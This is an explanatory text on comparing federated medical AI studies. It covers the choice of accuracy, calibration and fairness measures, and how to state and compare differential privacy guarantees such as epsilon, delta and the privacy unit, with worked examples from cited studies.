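| Spearman correlation | Agreement between two rankings | 1 | Time series: 0.96, then 0.91 (epsilon 3) |
| Integrated Brier score | Squared error of predicted survival chances, averaged over time | 0 | Clinical tables: 17, then 21 (epsilon 1) |
| Fréchet inception distance | Difference between generated and real images, in features from an image-recognition network | 0 | Heart MRI: 15.4, then 29.8 (epsilon 1) |

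A reader has to know that higher values are better in the first five rows and worse in the last two. The units also vary. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so the 17 must mean 0.17.

### Which measures convert into each other

Dice and F1 have the same formula. In the earlier tumour outline example, the model marked 80 pixels, of which 60 were among the radiologist's 100. Its *precision*, the share of marked pixels that were right, was 75%, and its *recall*, the share of the radiologist's pixels it found, was 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, which is also the Dice score. In practice, researchers usually calculate Dice for each scan and average the results, but calculate F1 once over all patients, so the two scores still measure performance on different tasks.

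Readers can calculate accuracy, precision and F1 if a paper reports three numbers: the share of diseased patients the model identifies (*sensitivity*, or recall), the share of healthy patients it correctly classifies as healthy (*specificity*), and the share of test patients who have the disease. An AUC can't be converted into sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, precision or F1 because it covers every possible decision threshold, while each of those measures describes a single threshold. The Fréchet distance measures how closely artificial images resemble real ones, not diagnostic accuracy.

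The abdominal CT row switches measures, giving an AUC of 96% without privacy and a Dice score of 94% with it. A reader might conclude that privacy lowered performance by two points, but AUC and Dice scores aren't directly comparable. The model was a U-Net, a network designed to outline organs, so the 96% is probably a mislabelled Dice score, but the table doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

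Even within one measure, equal losses can mean different things. The fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 97.4% on chest CT is 2.1 points, but it means about five times as many errors. On tissue slides, another team's accuracy fell further, from 82% to 78%, but errors rose by only about a fifth. A third team's accuracy fell from 30% to 27%, and interpreting that loss requires knowing how many classes the model had to choose from and how common each was.

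### Rare diseases

When few patients have a disease, accuracy can rank a useless model above a useful one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A model that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 95%, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives all patients the same score, which makes every comparison between a diseased and a healthy patient a tie. A second model finds 40 of the 50 diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 95 of the 950 healthy ones, but its accuracy is only 89.5%.

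The share of diseased patients in the test set also changes the scores of a model that hasn't changed at all. Here is the second model on the original patients and on a test set in which half the patients are diseased:

| | 50 of 1,000 diseased | 500 of 1,000 diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85% |
| Precision | 30% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

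Disease is far more common in many public datasets than in the clinic. If one team tests on such a dataset and another on a screening population, the gap between their F1 scores may not reflect any difference between the models. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both columns because it averages sensitivity and specificity.

Researchers often add a *precision-recall* measure when a disease is rare. They rank patients from highest score to lowest, note the precision at each diseased patient, and average those values. Papers usually call the result AUPRC or PR-AUC, for the area under the precision-recall curve. If the diseased patients in a list of ten are in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. The AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. If each of the eight healthy patients is replaced with ten identical ones, the AUC is still 0.875, but 20 healthy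 patients now rank above the second diseased one, so the precision there falls to 2/22 and the average to 0.55.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, whatever the prevalence. Precision-recall measures show how many of the people ranked highest are actually ill, which matters to a clinic that can test only those people. Guessing gives a precision-recall score about equal to the disease's prevalence. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from 4,716 men in 13 European cities, of whom 10.5% had HIV. Its best conventional model had an AUC of 0.696 and a precision-recall score of 0.235. The second figure is much lower than the first, but it is more than twice the score of about 0.105 expected from guessing. Readers can't make this comparison if a paper reports a precision-recall score without the prevalence.

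AUC and the precision-recall measure can also disagree about which model is better. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), two models trained on pooled data from three institutions were within 0.011 of each other on AUC at every site, but one led by 0.011 to 0.024 on the precision-recall measure.

Doctors act on a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm, so they need to know the model's sensitivity, specificity and precision at that threshold. These measures depend on the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the model. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a federated method that raised the AUC at one site from 0.947 to 0.959 without a matching gain in balanced accuracy. The likely reason is that the site had few positive cases and the best threshold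 had not moved with the scores. Researchers should choose the threshold on validation data, as Rahman's team did. If they choose it on the test patients, the reported sensitivity and specificity will be too high.

### Averaging over hospitals

A federated study produces a result for each hospital but usually reports one overall figure. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 at a hospital with 900 test patients and 0.70 at one with 100, the average AUC is 0.88 when weighted by patients and 0.80 when each hospital counts equally. The weighted average describes performance for a typical patient in the project and the unweighted average describes performance at a typical hospital, so a paper has to state which it reports. In the iron deficiency study, the two sites had AUCs of 0.959 and 0.867, and the unweighted average of 0.913 differs from each by 0.046.

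Researchers can also put all the patients in one list and calculate a single *pooled* AUC. This may not be close to either average because it also compares diseased patients at one hospital with healthy patients at another. Suppose two hospitals each have one diseased and one healthy patient, with model outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 at hospital A and 0.5 and 0.2 at hospital B. Each hospital has an AUC of 1. In the pooled list, B's diseased patient scores below A's healthy one, so only three of the four diseased–healthy pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

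Pooling can also make the AUC too high, which is a worse error. Suppose nine of ten patients at hospital A and one of ten at hospital B have the disease, and a model gives everyone at A a score of 0.8 and everyone at B a score of 0.2. The AUC is 0.5 at each hospital because the model can't tell diseased from healthy patients at either one. The pooled AUC is 0.90 because the model has learned which hospital has more disease. A pooled AUC is therefore suspect whenever prevalence varies a lot between clients.

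The heart MRI study by Linardos and colleagues shows how much the choice of summary matters. Its models reached an AUC of 0.731 when hospitals were weighted by size during training and 0.768 when they were weighted equally. The table breaks down both AUCs by the centre left out of training, with the number of patients in brackets. The two averages in the last rows are calculated from the centre results.

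| Test centre | Weighted by size | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Vall d'Hebron (46) | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| Sagrada Familia (70) | 0.807 | 0.854 |
| ACDC (40) | 0.472 | 0.471 |
| SantPau (24) | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Overall figure in the paper | 0.731 | 0.768 |
| Average weighted by patients | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Unweighted average | 0.752 | 0.765 |

The paper's overall figure matches neither average, probably because the team calculated it from the pooled predictions. Equal weighting improves the AUC by 0.037, 0.020 or 0.014, depending on which of these three summaries is used. Nearly all the improvement comes from Sagrada Familia. At ACDC, both models did slightly worse than guessing, which cannot be seen in any of the overall figures.

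Linardos's team tried several ways of altering the training images. Their best overall result for an unseen centre was 0.791, from a federated model, while the best model trained on pooled data scored 0.776. At ACDC, however, the federated model scored 0.554 and the pooled one 0.743. The federated model is therefore the better choice by overall score, but the pooled model is better if the main concern is the worst-served hospital. ACDC had 40 patients, so neither of its scores is precise, but the gap is large enough to be worth reporting alongside the overall result.

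*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) is a good example of fuller reporting because it compares local and federated models at each site on three measures and gives separate results for clinics outside the federation. In a federation of 40 clinics, joint training raised the AUC from 0.541 to 0.624 at the participating clinics. At unseen clinics, the federated model reached only 0.562, against 0.656 for a model trained on pooled data.

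### Calibration

A model is well *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 200 patients a risk of 5%, about 10 of them should have the outcome. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, so researchers have to measure it separately.

Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, measured calibration in the heart-valve registry with two numbers. The *intercept*, ideally 0, shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The *slope*, ideally 1, shows whether they are too extreme or too cautious. A slope below 1 means the model's high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low. The team called a model miscalibrated at a hospital if the 95% confidence interval for the intercept excluded 0 or the one for the slope excluded 1.

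At hospitals left out of training, the federated model and the model trained on pooled data both had an average AUC of 0.68, and both were miscalibrated at seven of the 16 hospitals, so federated training was not the cause. The federated model's average calibration intercept (0.01) and slope (1.04) were close to the ideal values of 0 and 1, but only because hospitals where it predicted too many deaths cancelled out hospitals where it predicted too few. Its AUC also ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 across hospitals. The count of seven may even be too low, since hospitals with few deaths have wide confidence intervals and the test can miss poor predictions there.

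Researchers can often repair calibration afterwards with *recalibration*, fitting a small correction that maps predicted risks to observed ones. When Yordanov's team skipped recalibration, the calibration of the federated models got significantly worse, but their AUCs did not. The version they used required hospitals to share patients' outcomes and predicted risks, so a study that reports good calibration should also state what the hospitals had to share to get it. The team notes that hospitals could learn the correction by federated training instead, though they did not test this.

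Poor calibration often results from attempts to correct for a rare outcome. To give deaths more weight in training, developers may count each one several times or add artificial ones. If each death counts 20 times, a model that learns perfectly will predict a risk of 20 × 0.02 / (20 × 0.02 + 0.98), or 29%, for a patient whose true risk is 2%. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, studied this with models that predict death in hospital. They simulated one federation from 12 care units of a Boston hospital, where 2.35% of stays ended in death, and another from 49 American hospitals, where 9.97% did. Corrections for rare deaths distorted the predicted risks, and recalibration on validation data fixed the distortion without reducing the AUC.

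In the Boston federation, SMOTE, a correction that creates artificial cases between real ones, lowered the AUC by up to 0.074 when each care unit applied it to its own data. The best federated algorithm never beat the runner-up by more than 0.008, so an apparent difference between algorithms in separate papers could easily be an effect of SMOTE.

Few studies report calibration. None of the nine earlier studies that Tertulino and colleagues tabulate did so. Of the 22 heart studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, two reported it explicitly and one reported it partly.

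The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), reflects both calibration and ranking, but it too depends on prevalence. If 3% of patients die and a model gives everyone a risk of 3%, its Brier score is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. This is close to the ideal of 0, although the model doesn't distinguish between patients at all. If half the patients die, giving everyone a risk of 50% scores 0.25. A Brier score is therefore only informative when compared with the score from predicting the prevalence for every patient.

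### Patient subgroups

A good average can also hide poor results for women, older patients or an ethnic minority. Privacy noise can do extra harm to small groups, yet Mohammadi and colleagues list only five of the 74 studies as comparing subgroups. All five looked at age and sex, and one also looked at race. Only three, all by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, compared subgroups at several values of epsilon. The other two can reveal a gap at one level of privacy but not whether it widens as privacy gets stricter. No study in the heart review had a formal subgroup analysis.

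The choice of measure can create or remove a gap between patient groups. The most common measure in the differential privacy studies is the *statistical parity difference*, which compares how often the model gives a positive result in two groups. Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a disease, and a model diagnoses everyone correctly. Its statistical parity difference is 15 percentage points, and a model could only bring this to zero by making mistakes. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that equal rates may be the wrong goal when a disease is more common in one group.

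The *equal opportunity difference* compares sensitivity between groups and would be zero for this perfect model. It is a better choice when the main harm is a missed diagnosis. A separate AUC for each group is also useful, but the AUCs can be equal even when sensitivity differs. For example, if a model ranks women as well as it ranks men but gives diseased women lower scores than diseased men, a single threshold will miss a larger share of the diseased women. Noise from differential privacy may also disturb calibration, which makes comparisons at a fixed threshold less reliable.

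### What to report

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed guidance on choosing measures for medical images, which a large international group agreed on through several rounds of consultation. A research team first describes its problem in a structured list called a "problem fingerprint", which covers what doctors care about, the size and shape of the structures, how unbalanced the data are and what the model produces. An online tool then uses this description to guide the team to suitable measures.

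The guidance warns about three kinds of mistake, any of which can spoil a comparison of private models. The first is treating the problem as the wrong type. For example, a model that outlines a 10,000-pixel tumour perfectly but misses three tumours of 100 pixels each still has a Dice score of 0.985, so a measure that counts tumours would be better. The second is choosing a measure that suits the task in general but not the data. Missing two pixels barely changes the Dice score for a large tumour, but reduces it to 0.67 for a tumour of four pixels. The third is averaging wrongly, for instance by ignoring that images come from different hospitals or that some patients have many more images than others.

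Choosing a single measure for every study would mean making one judgement about which errors matter, and that judgement depends on how a model will be used. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of them diseased. Model X has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 70%, so it misses 2 patients and raises 285 false alarms. Model Y has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%, so it misses 15 patients and raises 38 false alarms. Both have a balanced accuracy of 83%, but Y has the higher accuracy, at 95% to X's 71%. A doctor screening for a treatable cancer with a cheap follow-up test would want X, and a surgeon deciding whom to operate on would want Y. The choice of measure also depends on the task, since no single number can sensibly assess both a predicted risk of death and a predicted outline of a liver.

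A fixed minimum set of measures for each type of task is more realistic. For a model that diagnoses a disease or predicts an outcome, a comparable paper would give:

- The number of patients with and without the disease in the test set, in total and at each hospital.
- The AUC, with a precision-recall measure as well if the disease is rare.
- The counts of correct and wrong results among diseased and healthy patients, at a threshold fixed before testing. From these four counts, readers can calculate accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 themselves.
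- The result at each hospital, and the rule behind any overall figure.
- The calibration intercept and slope at each hospital, before and after any recalibration.
- Sensitivity and AUC by age group and sex, and by other groups that matter for the disease.

For a model that outlines structures, the Dice score for each patient and the number of missed structures would replace the AUC and the four counts. Studies should report each measure with a confidence interval, both for the model without privacy protection and for every epsilon tested.

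## Stating a differential privacy guarantee so that it can be compared

Reporting accuracy at every epsilon helps readers compare studies only if epsilon means the same thing in each. Two papers can both report an epsilon of 2 even though one guarantee protects a single X-ray and the other protects everything a patient contributed. They can also differ in whether epsilon covers the whole training run or a single round. The formal definition shows where these differences arise.

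### What epsilon and delta limit

Take a training procedure M that uses random numbers, and two *neighbouring* datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) falls in S] + δ

Here ε is epsilon, δ is delta and e is about 2.718. If ε and δ were both 0, each possible model would be equally likely to result from either dataset, so the model could reveal nothing about the record. The condition applies to each record in turn, so the model could not learn anything from the others either.

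The definition limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the attacker has a rule for deciding from the released model whether Mrs Lind's scan was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the rule answers yes. If D contains her scan and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attacker's *true positive rate*, the chance of a yes when her scan was in the data. The probability on the right is the *false positive rate*, the chance of a yes when it was not. The true positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

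The true positive rate is also at most 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ)/e^ε, which follows from swapping the two datasets and looking at the attacker's "no" answers. The smaller of the two limits applies. The table uses a false positive rate of 1% and a δ of 0.00001.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

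An attacker who labels 1% of people as training patients at random finds 1% of the training patients. At the same 1% false positive rate, an attack can find at most 2.7% of them if epsilon is 1, but practically all of them if epsilon is 8. An epsilon of 8 guarantees that an attack finds no more than half only when the false positive rate is below about 1 in 6,000. These limits are for the strongest conceivable attacker, and measured attacks usually find far fewer patients.

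Delta is the part of the limit that doesn't shrink as the attacker becomes more careful. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.00001. With 100,000 patients, it would expose one on average. Researchers therefore try to keep delta well below one divided by the number of records.

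### One image, one patient or one hospital

The "record" in the definition can be an image, a patient or a hospital, and this choice can matter more than the size of epsilon. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, for example, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) calculated what their image-level guarantee meant for a patient. They used DP-SGD to retrain only the projection heads of BioViL-T, a public model that matches chest X-rays to written reports. These heads are the small final layers that make images and text comparable. The training data were 154,611 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public X-ray collection from a Boston hospital. The guarantee had an epsilon of 1.99 and a delta of 0.000006 per image, but one patient had 124 images.

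A guarantee for one record implies a guarantee for a group of q records, such as one patient's q images. Removing the images one at a time can multiply a probability by e^ε and add δ at each step, and later steps also multiply the deltas that earlier steps added. The group's epsilon is therefore q × ε, and its delta is at most q × e^((q−1)ε) × δ.

| Images from one patient | Epsilon | Delta | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
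|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.000006 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.000088 | 53.7% |
| 5 | 9.96 | 0.086 | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 13.94 | 6.5 | 100% |

A delta above 1 gives no privacy guarantee, because no probability can exceed 1. The rule gives a delta of 0.76 for a patient with six images and a delta above 1 for a patient with seven or more. For the patient with 124 images, it gives an epsilon of 247 and a delta with more than a hundred digits.

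The group rule is crude, so this result shows only that the image-level proof gives that patient no meaningful guarantee, not that an attacker could identify them. A patient-level guarantee requires a different training run, in which each step samples patients instead of images and clips each patient's combined gradient. An easier option is to limit the number of images per patient before training. With at most two each, the same noise, sampling rate and number of steps would give every patient at least the guarantee in the second row.

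The number of images per patient varies between datasets, so equal image-level epsilons don't protect typical patients equally. In the frontal X-ray sets that Tayebi Arasteh's team used, the average number of images per patient is 3.5 in MIMIC-CXR, 2.7 in CheXpert Plus and 1.5 in ReXGradient-160K. An image-level epsilon of 2 can also protect a patient less than a patient-level epsilon of 4. For a patient with three images, the group rule converts the image-level guarantee to an epsilon of 5.97 with a delta of about 0.001.

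The strictest privacy unit is a whole hospital, since a guarantee that hides a hospital's participation also hides that of each of its patients. This guarantee greatly reduces accuracy in a small federation. If four hospitals of equal size take part, for example, the noise has to hide the effect of a quarter of the data.

### Delta, neighbours, batches and accountants

Even with the same unit and the same noise, two teams can calculate different epsilons, and one reason is that they use different deltas. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) considers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation 1.41 times the largest change that one record can cause. The same formula gives an epsilon of 4.49 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, 2.94 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.25 at 0.19. The noise and the protection are identical in all three cases, so a reader can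 compare epsilons only at the same delta.

Epsilon also depends on which datasets count as "neighbouring". Under the *add/remove* definition, one dataset has one more record than the other. Under *substitution*, both have the same number of records, and one record differs. DP-SGD limits the length of each record's gradient, so adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most that limit. Replacing a record can change the sum by twice as much if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. For example, a single training step on all the data, with noise whose standard deviation is twice the limit and a delta of 10⁻⁵, has an epsilon of 2.0 under add/remove and 4.4 under substitution.

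Epsilon also depends on how a program draws its batches. A privacy accountant for DP-SGD usually assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which each image enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. In the X-ray study, this probability was 128 in 154,611, or about 1 in 1,200, at each of about 181,000 steps. Because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given image, the accountant can calculate a much lower epsilon than if every step used every image.

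Ordinary training software instead shuffles the images and cuts them into batches of equal size, which suits graphics processors better. With Poisson sampling and an average batch of 128, the size typically varies by about 11 either way. Shuffling uses every image exactly once in each pass through the data, so the proof for Poisson sampling doesn't apply. If a team shuffles its images but calculates epsilon with a Poisson accountant, the reported epsilon is for a procedure the team did not run, and the true epsilon may be higher. A paper therefore has to state both the sampling method assumed in the epsilon calculation and the one used in training.

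Different accountants can also give different epsilons for the same procedure. Terada and colleagues traced how the US Census Bureau arrived at the epsilon of 19.61 that it announced for part of the 2020 census. The Bureau had tracked privacy loss using another form of differential privacy, which uses a number called rho, and converted the result to epsilon at the end. The table shows the epsilons that different calculations give for the same rho at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

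| Calculation | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| Newest of three published conversion formulas | 17.44 |
| First older formula | 18.20 |
| Second older formula | 17.73 |
| Convert the figures for people and housing separately, then add the rounded results | 19.61 |

The last row gives the figure in the Bureau's press release. Adding two guarantees also adds their deltas, so the matching delta is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The research paper on the algorithm names one of the older formulas, but the Bureau's published code uses the newest. The published figures are also evidence for the newest formula, since neither of the older ones reproduces them.

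### Noise from each hospital or from the server

In federated learning, the same epsilon can also protect against different people. Suppose each of 16 hospitals adds enough noise to protect its own update from the server before sending it. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation four times that of one hospital's noise. If the server adds the noise instead, it needs to add only as much as one hospital did. Projects using either approach could report the same epsilon, but adding the noise at the server would give a more accurate model.

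The extra noise protects patients against the server's operator. The averaged model contains noise from all 16 hospitals, so the epsilon for people who see only that model is lower than the reported one. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add a quarter as much noise, because the operator sees only the sum. This gives the same accuracy as adding noise at the server, without showing the operator any single update, as long as all the hospitals add their share. Papers would be easier to compare if they stated an epsilon for each kind of observer, or at least named the observer that their epsilon covers.

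### An Alzheimer's study with an epsilon for each round

Federated training takes many rounds, and each round releases more information, so a per-round epsilon can't be compared with an epsilon for a whole run. Hoang's (2025) master's dissertation at the University of Surrey, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, shows how large the difference can be.

Hoang trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a multi-centre study. The development data came from 797 people, 490 of them healthy. The Alzheimer's group included people with late mild cognitive impairment, who often go on to develop dementia. Another 100 people, half of them healthy, formed the test set. Hoang kept one scan per person, which prevents one kind of leakage between training and testing and means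 that a privacy guarantee for each scan is also a guarantee for each patient.

Hoang simulated the federation on one graphics processor, with two, three or four clients, each a group of whole research centres. A program sorted the centres by number of scans and assigned each in turn to the client with the fewest scans so far. The clients had different scanners and patients, as real hospitals do, but were similar in size.

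In the privacy experiments, each client added Gaussian noise to its model before sending it to the server, for 100 rounds. Hoang compared two methods:

- The fixed method used the same epsilon in every round, between 100 and 2,000.
- The adaptive method started from one of these values and raised epsilon by about 5% per round, with no upper limit, so the noise shrank as training went on. It also gave less noise to the parts of the network whose parameters varied little, down to a tenth of the normal amount.

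With two clients and a starting epsilon of 2,000, the adaptive method reached 80.4% accuracy, the best result with noise. The same starting value gave 78.6% with three clients and 76.6% with four. A model trained on pooled data without noise scored 78.6%, and Hoang attributes the private model's lead to the noise preventing overfitting. But that pooled model used a network modified to suit differential privacy, and the original network scored 80.2%. The 1.8-point lead over the modified network amounts to fewer than two of the 100 test patients, so the safest reading is that this amount of noise did no measurable harm.

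The dissertation states its guarantee per round, and Hoang acknowledges in the limitations section that it does not calculate the total over all rounds. The simplest way to get the total is to add up the epsilons from each round, as this table does for the experiments with two clients.

| Stated epsilon | Fixed: accuracy | Fixed: sum over 100 rounds | Adaptive: accuracy | Adaptive: sum over 100 rounds |
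|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.2% | 10,000 | 60.8% | 319,000 |
| 500 | 70.2% | 50,000 | 75.6% | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 100,000 | 78.4% | 3.2 million |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 200,000 | 80.4% | 6.4 million |

Hoang concludes that the adaptive method is about five to seven points more accurate at the same privacy budget. The rows show gains of 4.8 to 6.4 points, but in each row the adaptive method had a privacy budget about 32 times as large. The fixed method does better when the two are compared by total epsilon. It reached 75.6% with a total of 200,000, while the adaptive method reached 60.8% with 319,000. Adding the squares of the epsilons, which is closer to how privacy loss accumulates under Gaussian noise, gives the same ranking.

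Even the single-round epsilons are too low. Hoang calculated the noise with a textbook formula whose proof covers only epsilons below 1. Under the exact formula for Gaussian noise, which Terada and colleagues reproduce, the noise for a stated epsilon of 100 gives an actual epsilon of about 300 in one round at the same delta of 10⁻⁵, and the noise for a stated epsilon of 2,000 gives about 87,000. The adaptive method adds less noise to some parameters, which raises epsilon further. The amount of that noise also depends on weights that the client learned from its patients' data.

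It is also unclear what one "record" is in this study. The dissertation describes each client's contribution as differentially private, which suggests that the unit is a group of hospitals. But Hoang also changed the network so that each scan's gradient would be independent of the others, which matters for a per-scan guarantee.

With epsilons this large, the unit hardly matters. Since e^100 is about 10⁴³, the guarantee for a single round at the lowest setting would permit an attack that finds every training patient with fewer than one false alarm in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The abstract includes the phrase "rigorous privacy protection", but no useful mathematical guarantee remains. The noise may still stop real attacks, although Hoang did not test any. The experiments show how much noise a small 3D network can tolerate on a dataset of this size, and a later study could pair that result with a proper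 total epsilon or with attack tests.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues accounted for the total privacy loss more carefully. They released the model from epoch 18 of 150 but reported the epsilon for all 150 epochs, because they had chosen that version after looking at the whole run.

### Data outside the guarantee

A correct epsilon covers only the computations included in the privacy accounting, and teams usually use patient data in other ways too, most often for tuning. Suppose a team trains 20 models with different settings, each with an epsilon of 2, and publishes the best one. Because the choice of model also depends on the patients' data, the total epsilon must cover all 20 runs, and simple addition gives 40. Tighter accounting methods can give a lower total, but many papers report only the epsilon of the final run. Tuning on public data that contains none of the protected patients does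 not add to epsilon.

Validation patients can also fall outside the guarantee. In the X-ray study, the epsilon of 1.99 covered the training images but not the validation records, which the team used to choose the final version. Training also compared each image with a fixed set of 4,096 validation cases.

The guarantee also covered only a small part of the model. The team trained 263,424 parameters with noise, while BioViL-T has 137.6 million in total. BioViL-T's developers list MIMIC-CXR among its original training data, so some of the same patients may have influenced the other 99.8% of the parameters without noise. Starting from a pretrained model usually makes private training more accurate, but the epsilon covers a patient only if the earlier training did not use that patient's data.

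Software can report an epsilon for a run that has no privacy guarantee. Tayebi Arasteh's team showed this when they repeated their training with a more common method of matching images and text, which compares each X-ray with the other reports in the same batch. With this method, removing one patient's image changes the gradients of all the others, so limiting each gradient separately no longer limits that patient's total influence. The privacy accounting software still gave an epsilon of 1.99, because its only inputs are the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The team listed this run as having no privacy guarantee. Their main replacement for the method avoided the problem by comparing each image with fixed validation cases.

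The study mainly examines a separate risk, that an attacker could match anonymous X-rays to reports they already have. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't stop someone from using a good model to match two sets of records.

### What papers leave out

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found gaps in the reporting of delta, the accountant, the clipping norm and the noise multiplier, which a reader needs to check an epsilon. The *clipping norm* is the limit on the length of each gradient, and the *noise multiplier* is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that limit.

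Without delta, a reader can't tell whether an epsilon of 0.25 means strong protection or protection as weak as in the example above, where delta was 0.19. Without the accountant, a difference in accounting as large as the one in the census figures may be mistaken for a difference between methods. The noise multiplier is the most useful of the four, because a reader who also has the sampling rate, the sampling method and the number of steps can recalculate epsilon for any delta with any accountant. Even a study that used an outdated formula then remains comparable. The clipping norm doesn't affect epsilon for a given noise multiplier, but it can change accuracy a great deal, and another team needs it to repeat the training.

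A complete statement, which fits in a short table, also specifies the privacy unit, the maximum number of images per patient, the definition of neighbouring datasets, who adds the noise, and which data the team used for tuning.

### Other ways to report a guarantee

Some researchers think a single pair of epsilon and delta is a poor summary even when a paper explains it fully. Training with Gaussian noise satisfies a different epsilon for every delta, and the curve of all these pairs is its *privacy profile*. In *Beyond the Calibration Point*, Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) show that two DP-SGD settings can share one pair and differ everywhere else on the curve. This can easily happen by accident, for example when a team gets more GPU memory, uses larger batches and then adds noise until epsilon returns to its old value. Kaissis and colleagues cite experiments in which such a change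 weakened the defence against attacks that reconstruct training data.

Publishing the whole profile would reveal the difference, but two curves often cross, so neither setting is better at every point. Kaissis and colleagues therefore propose the *Δ-divergence*, a number for comparing two methods. For an attacker with a given prior belief that a patient was in the data, the best possible attack has some error rate under each method. The Δ-divergence is the largest gap between the two error rates over all possible prior beliefs. A value of 0.02 means that choosing the second method instead of the first could lower the attacker's error rate by at most two percentage points. This is easy to interpret, but it compares only two methods at a time and requires the full curve for both.

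A simpler option is to report mu, the single parameter of *Gaussian differential privacy*. Distinguishing a model trained with a patient's data from one trained without it is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single measurement came from, when their centres are mu standard deviations apart. With a mu of 1, an attacker with a false positive rate of 5% finds at most 26% of the training patients. Terada and colleagues describe a proposal by Gomez and colleagues (2026) to make mu the standard summary. Mu needs no delta and covers every false positive rate. Several releases are also easy to combine, since the total mu is the square root of the sum of their squared mus.

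Terada and colleagues propose a different number, the *operationally equivalent epsilon*. A researcher chooses a false positive rate (FPR) and calculates the highest true positive rate (TPR) that the original guarantee allows. The new epsilon is the one that would give the same limit with a delta of 0. It equals the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)).

For the census data, the announced epsilon of 19.61 and delta of 10⁻¹⁰ would allow an attacker with 1% false positives to succeed more than 99.9999% of the time. Under the Bureau's original privacy accounting, the same attacker succeeds at most 69.8% of the time, which gives an equivalent epsilon of ln(69.8), or 4.25. The equivalent epsilon is 2.94 at 5% false positives and 3.18 at 10%. The published epsilon made the protection look much weaker than it was because converting the guarantee to a single pair discarded most of it.

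The choice of summary can reverse a comparison. Terada's team compared Gaussian noise with Laplace noise at the same average squared error. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

| Summary | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise | More private by this summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (delta 0 for Laplace, 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian) | 1 | 4.49 | Laplace |
| Mu | 1.03 | 0.71 | Gaussian |
| Equivalent epsilon at 1% false positives | 1.00 | 1.66 | Laplace |
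| Equivalent epsilon at 25% false positives | 0.93 | 0.72 | Gaussian |

Laplace noise protects better than Gaussian noise against an attacker who claims that few people are in the dataset, and worse against one who claims that many are. Comparing the two by epsilon overstates the advantage of Laplace noise against the first attacker, and comparing them by mu doesn't show it. The equivalent epsilon shows where each kind of noise protects better, but only if the paper reports it at more than one false positive rate.

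NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226 (2025), treat epsilon as one part of a guarantee, along with the privacy unit, the algorithm and who has access to the raw data. According to Terada and colleagues, the guidelines also warn that a single epsilon-delta pair can greatly overstate what an attacker could do, and that full privacy curves are harder to interpret and compare.

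| Way of reporting | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of epsilon and delta | Comparison with most earlier papers | The guarantee at every other delta |
| Full privacy profile | Nearly the whole guarantee, including what later calculations need | A single number for ranking methods |
| Mu | One limit for all false positive rates, and easy addition | The epsilon scale, and precision when the noise isn't Gaussian |
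| Operationally equivalent epsilon | The exact limit at a chosen false positive rate, on the epsilon scale | The limits at other rates, and the ability to add up releases |
| NIST SP 800-226 | The unit, the algorithm and access to the data | A quick ranking of two studies |

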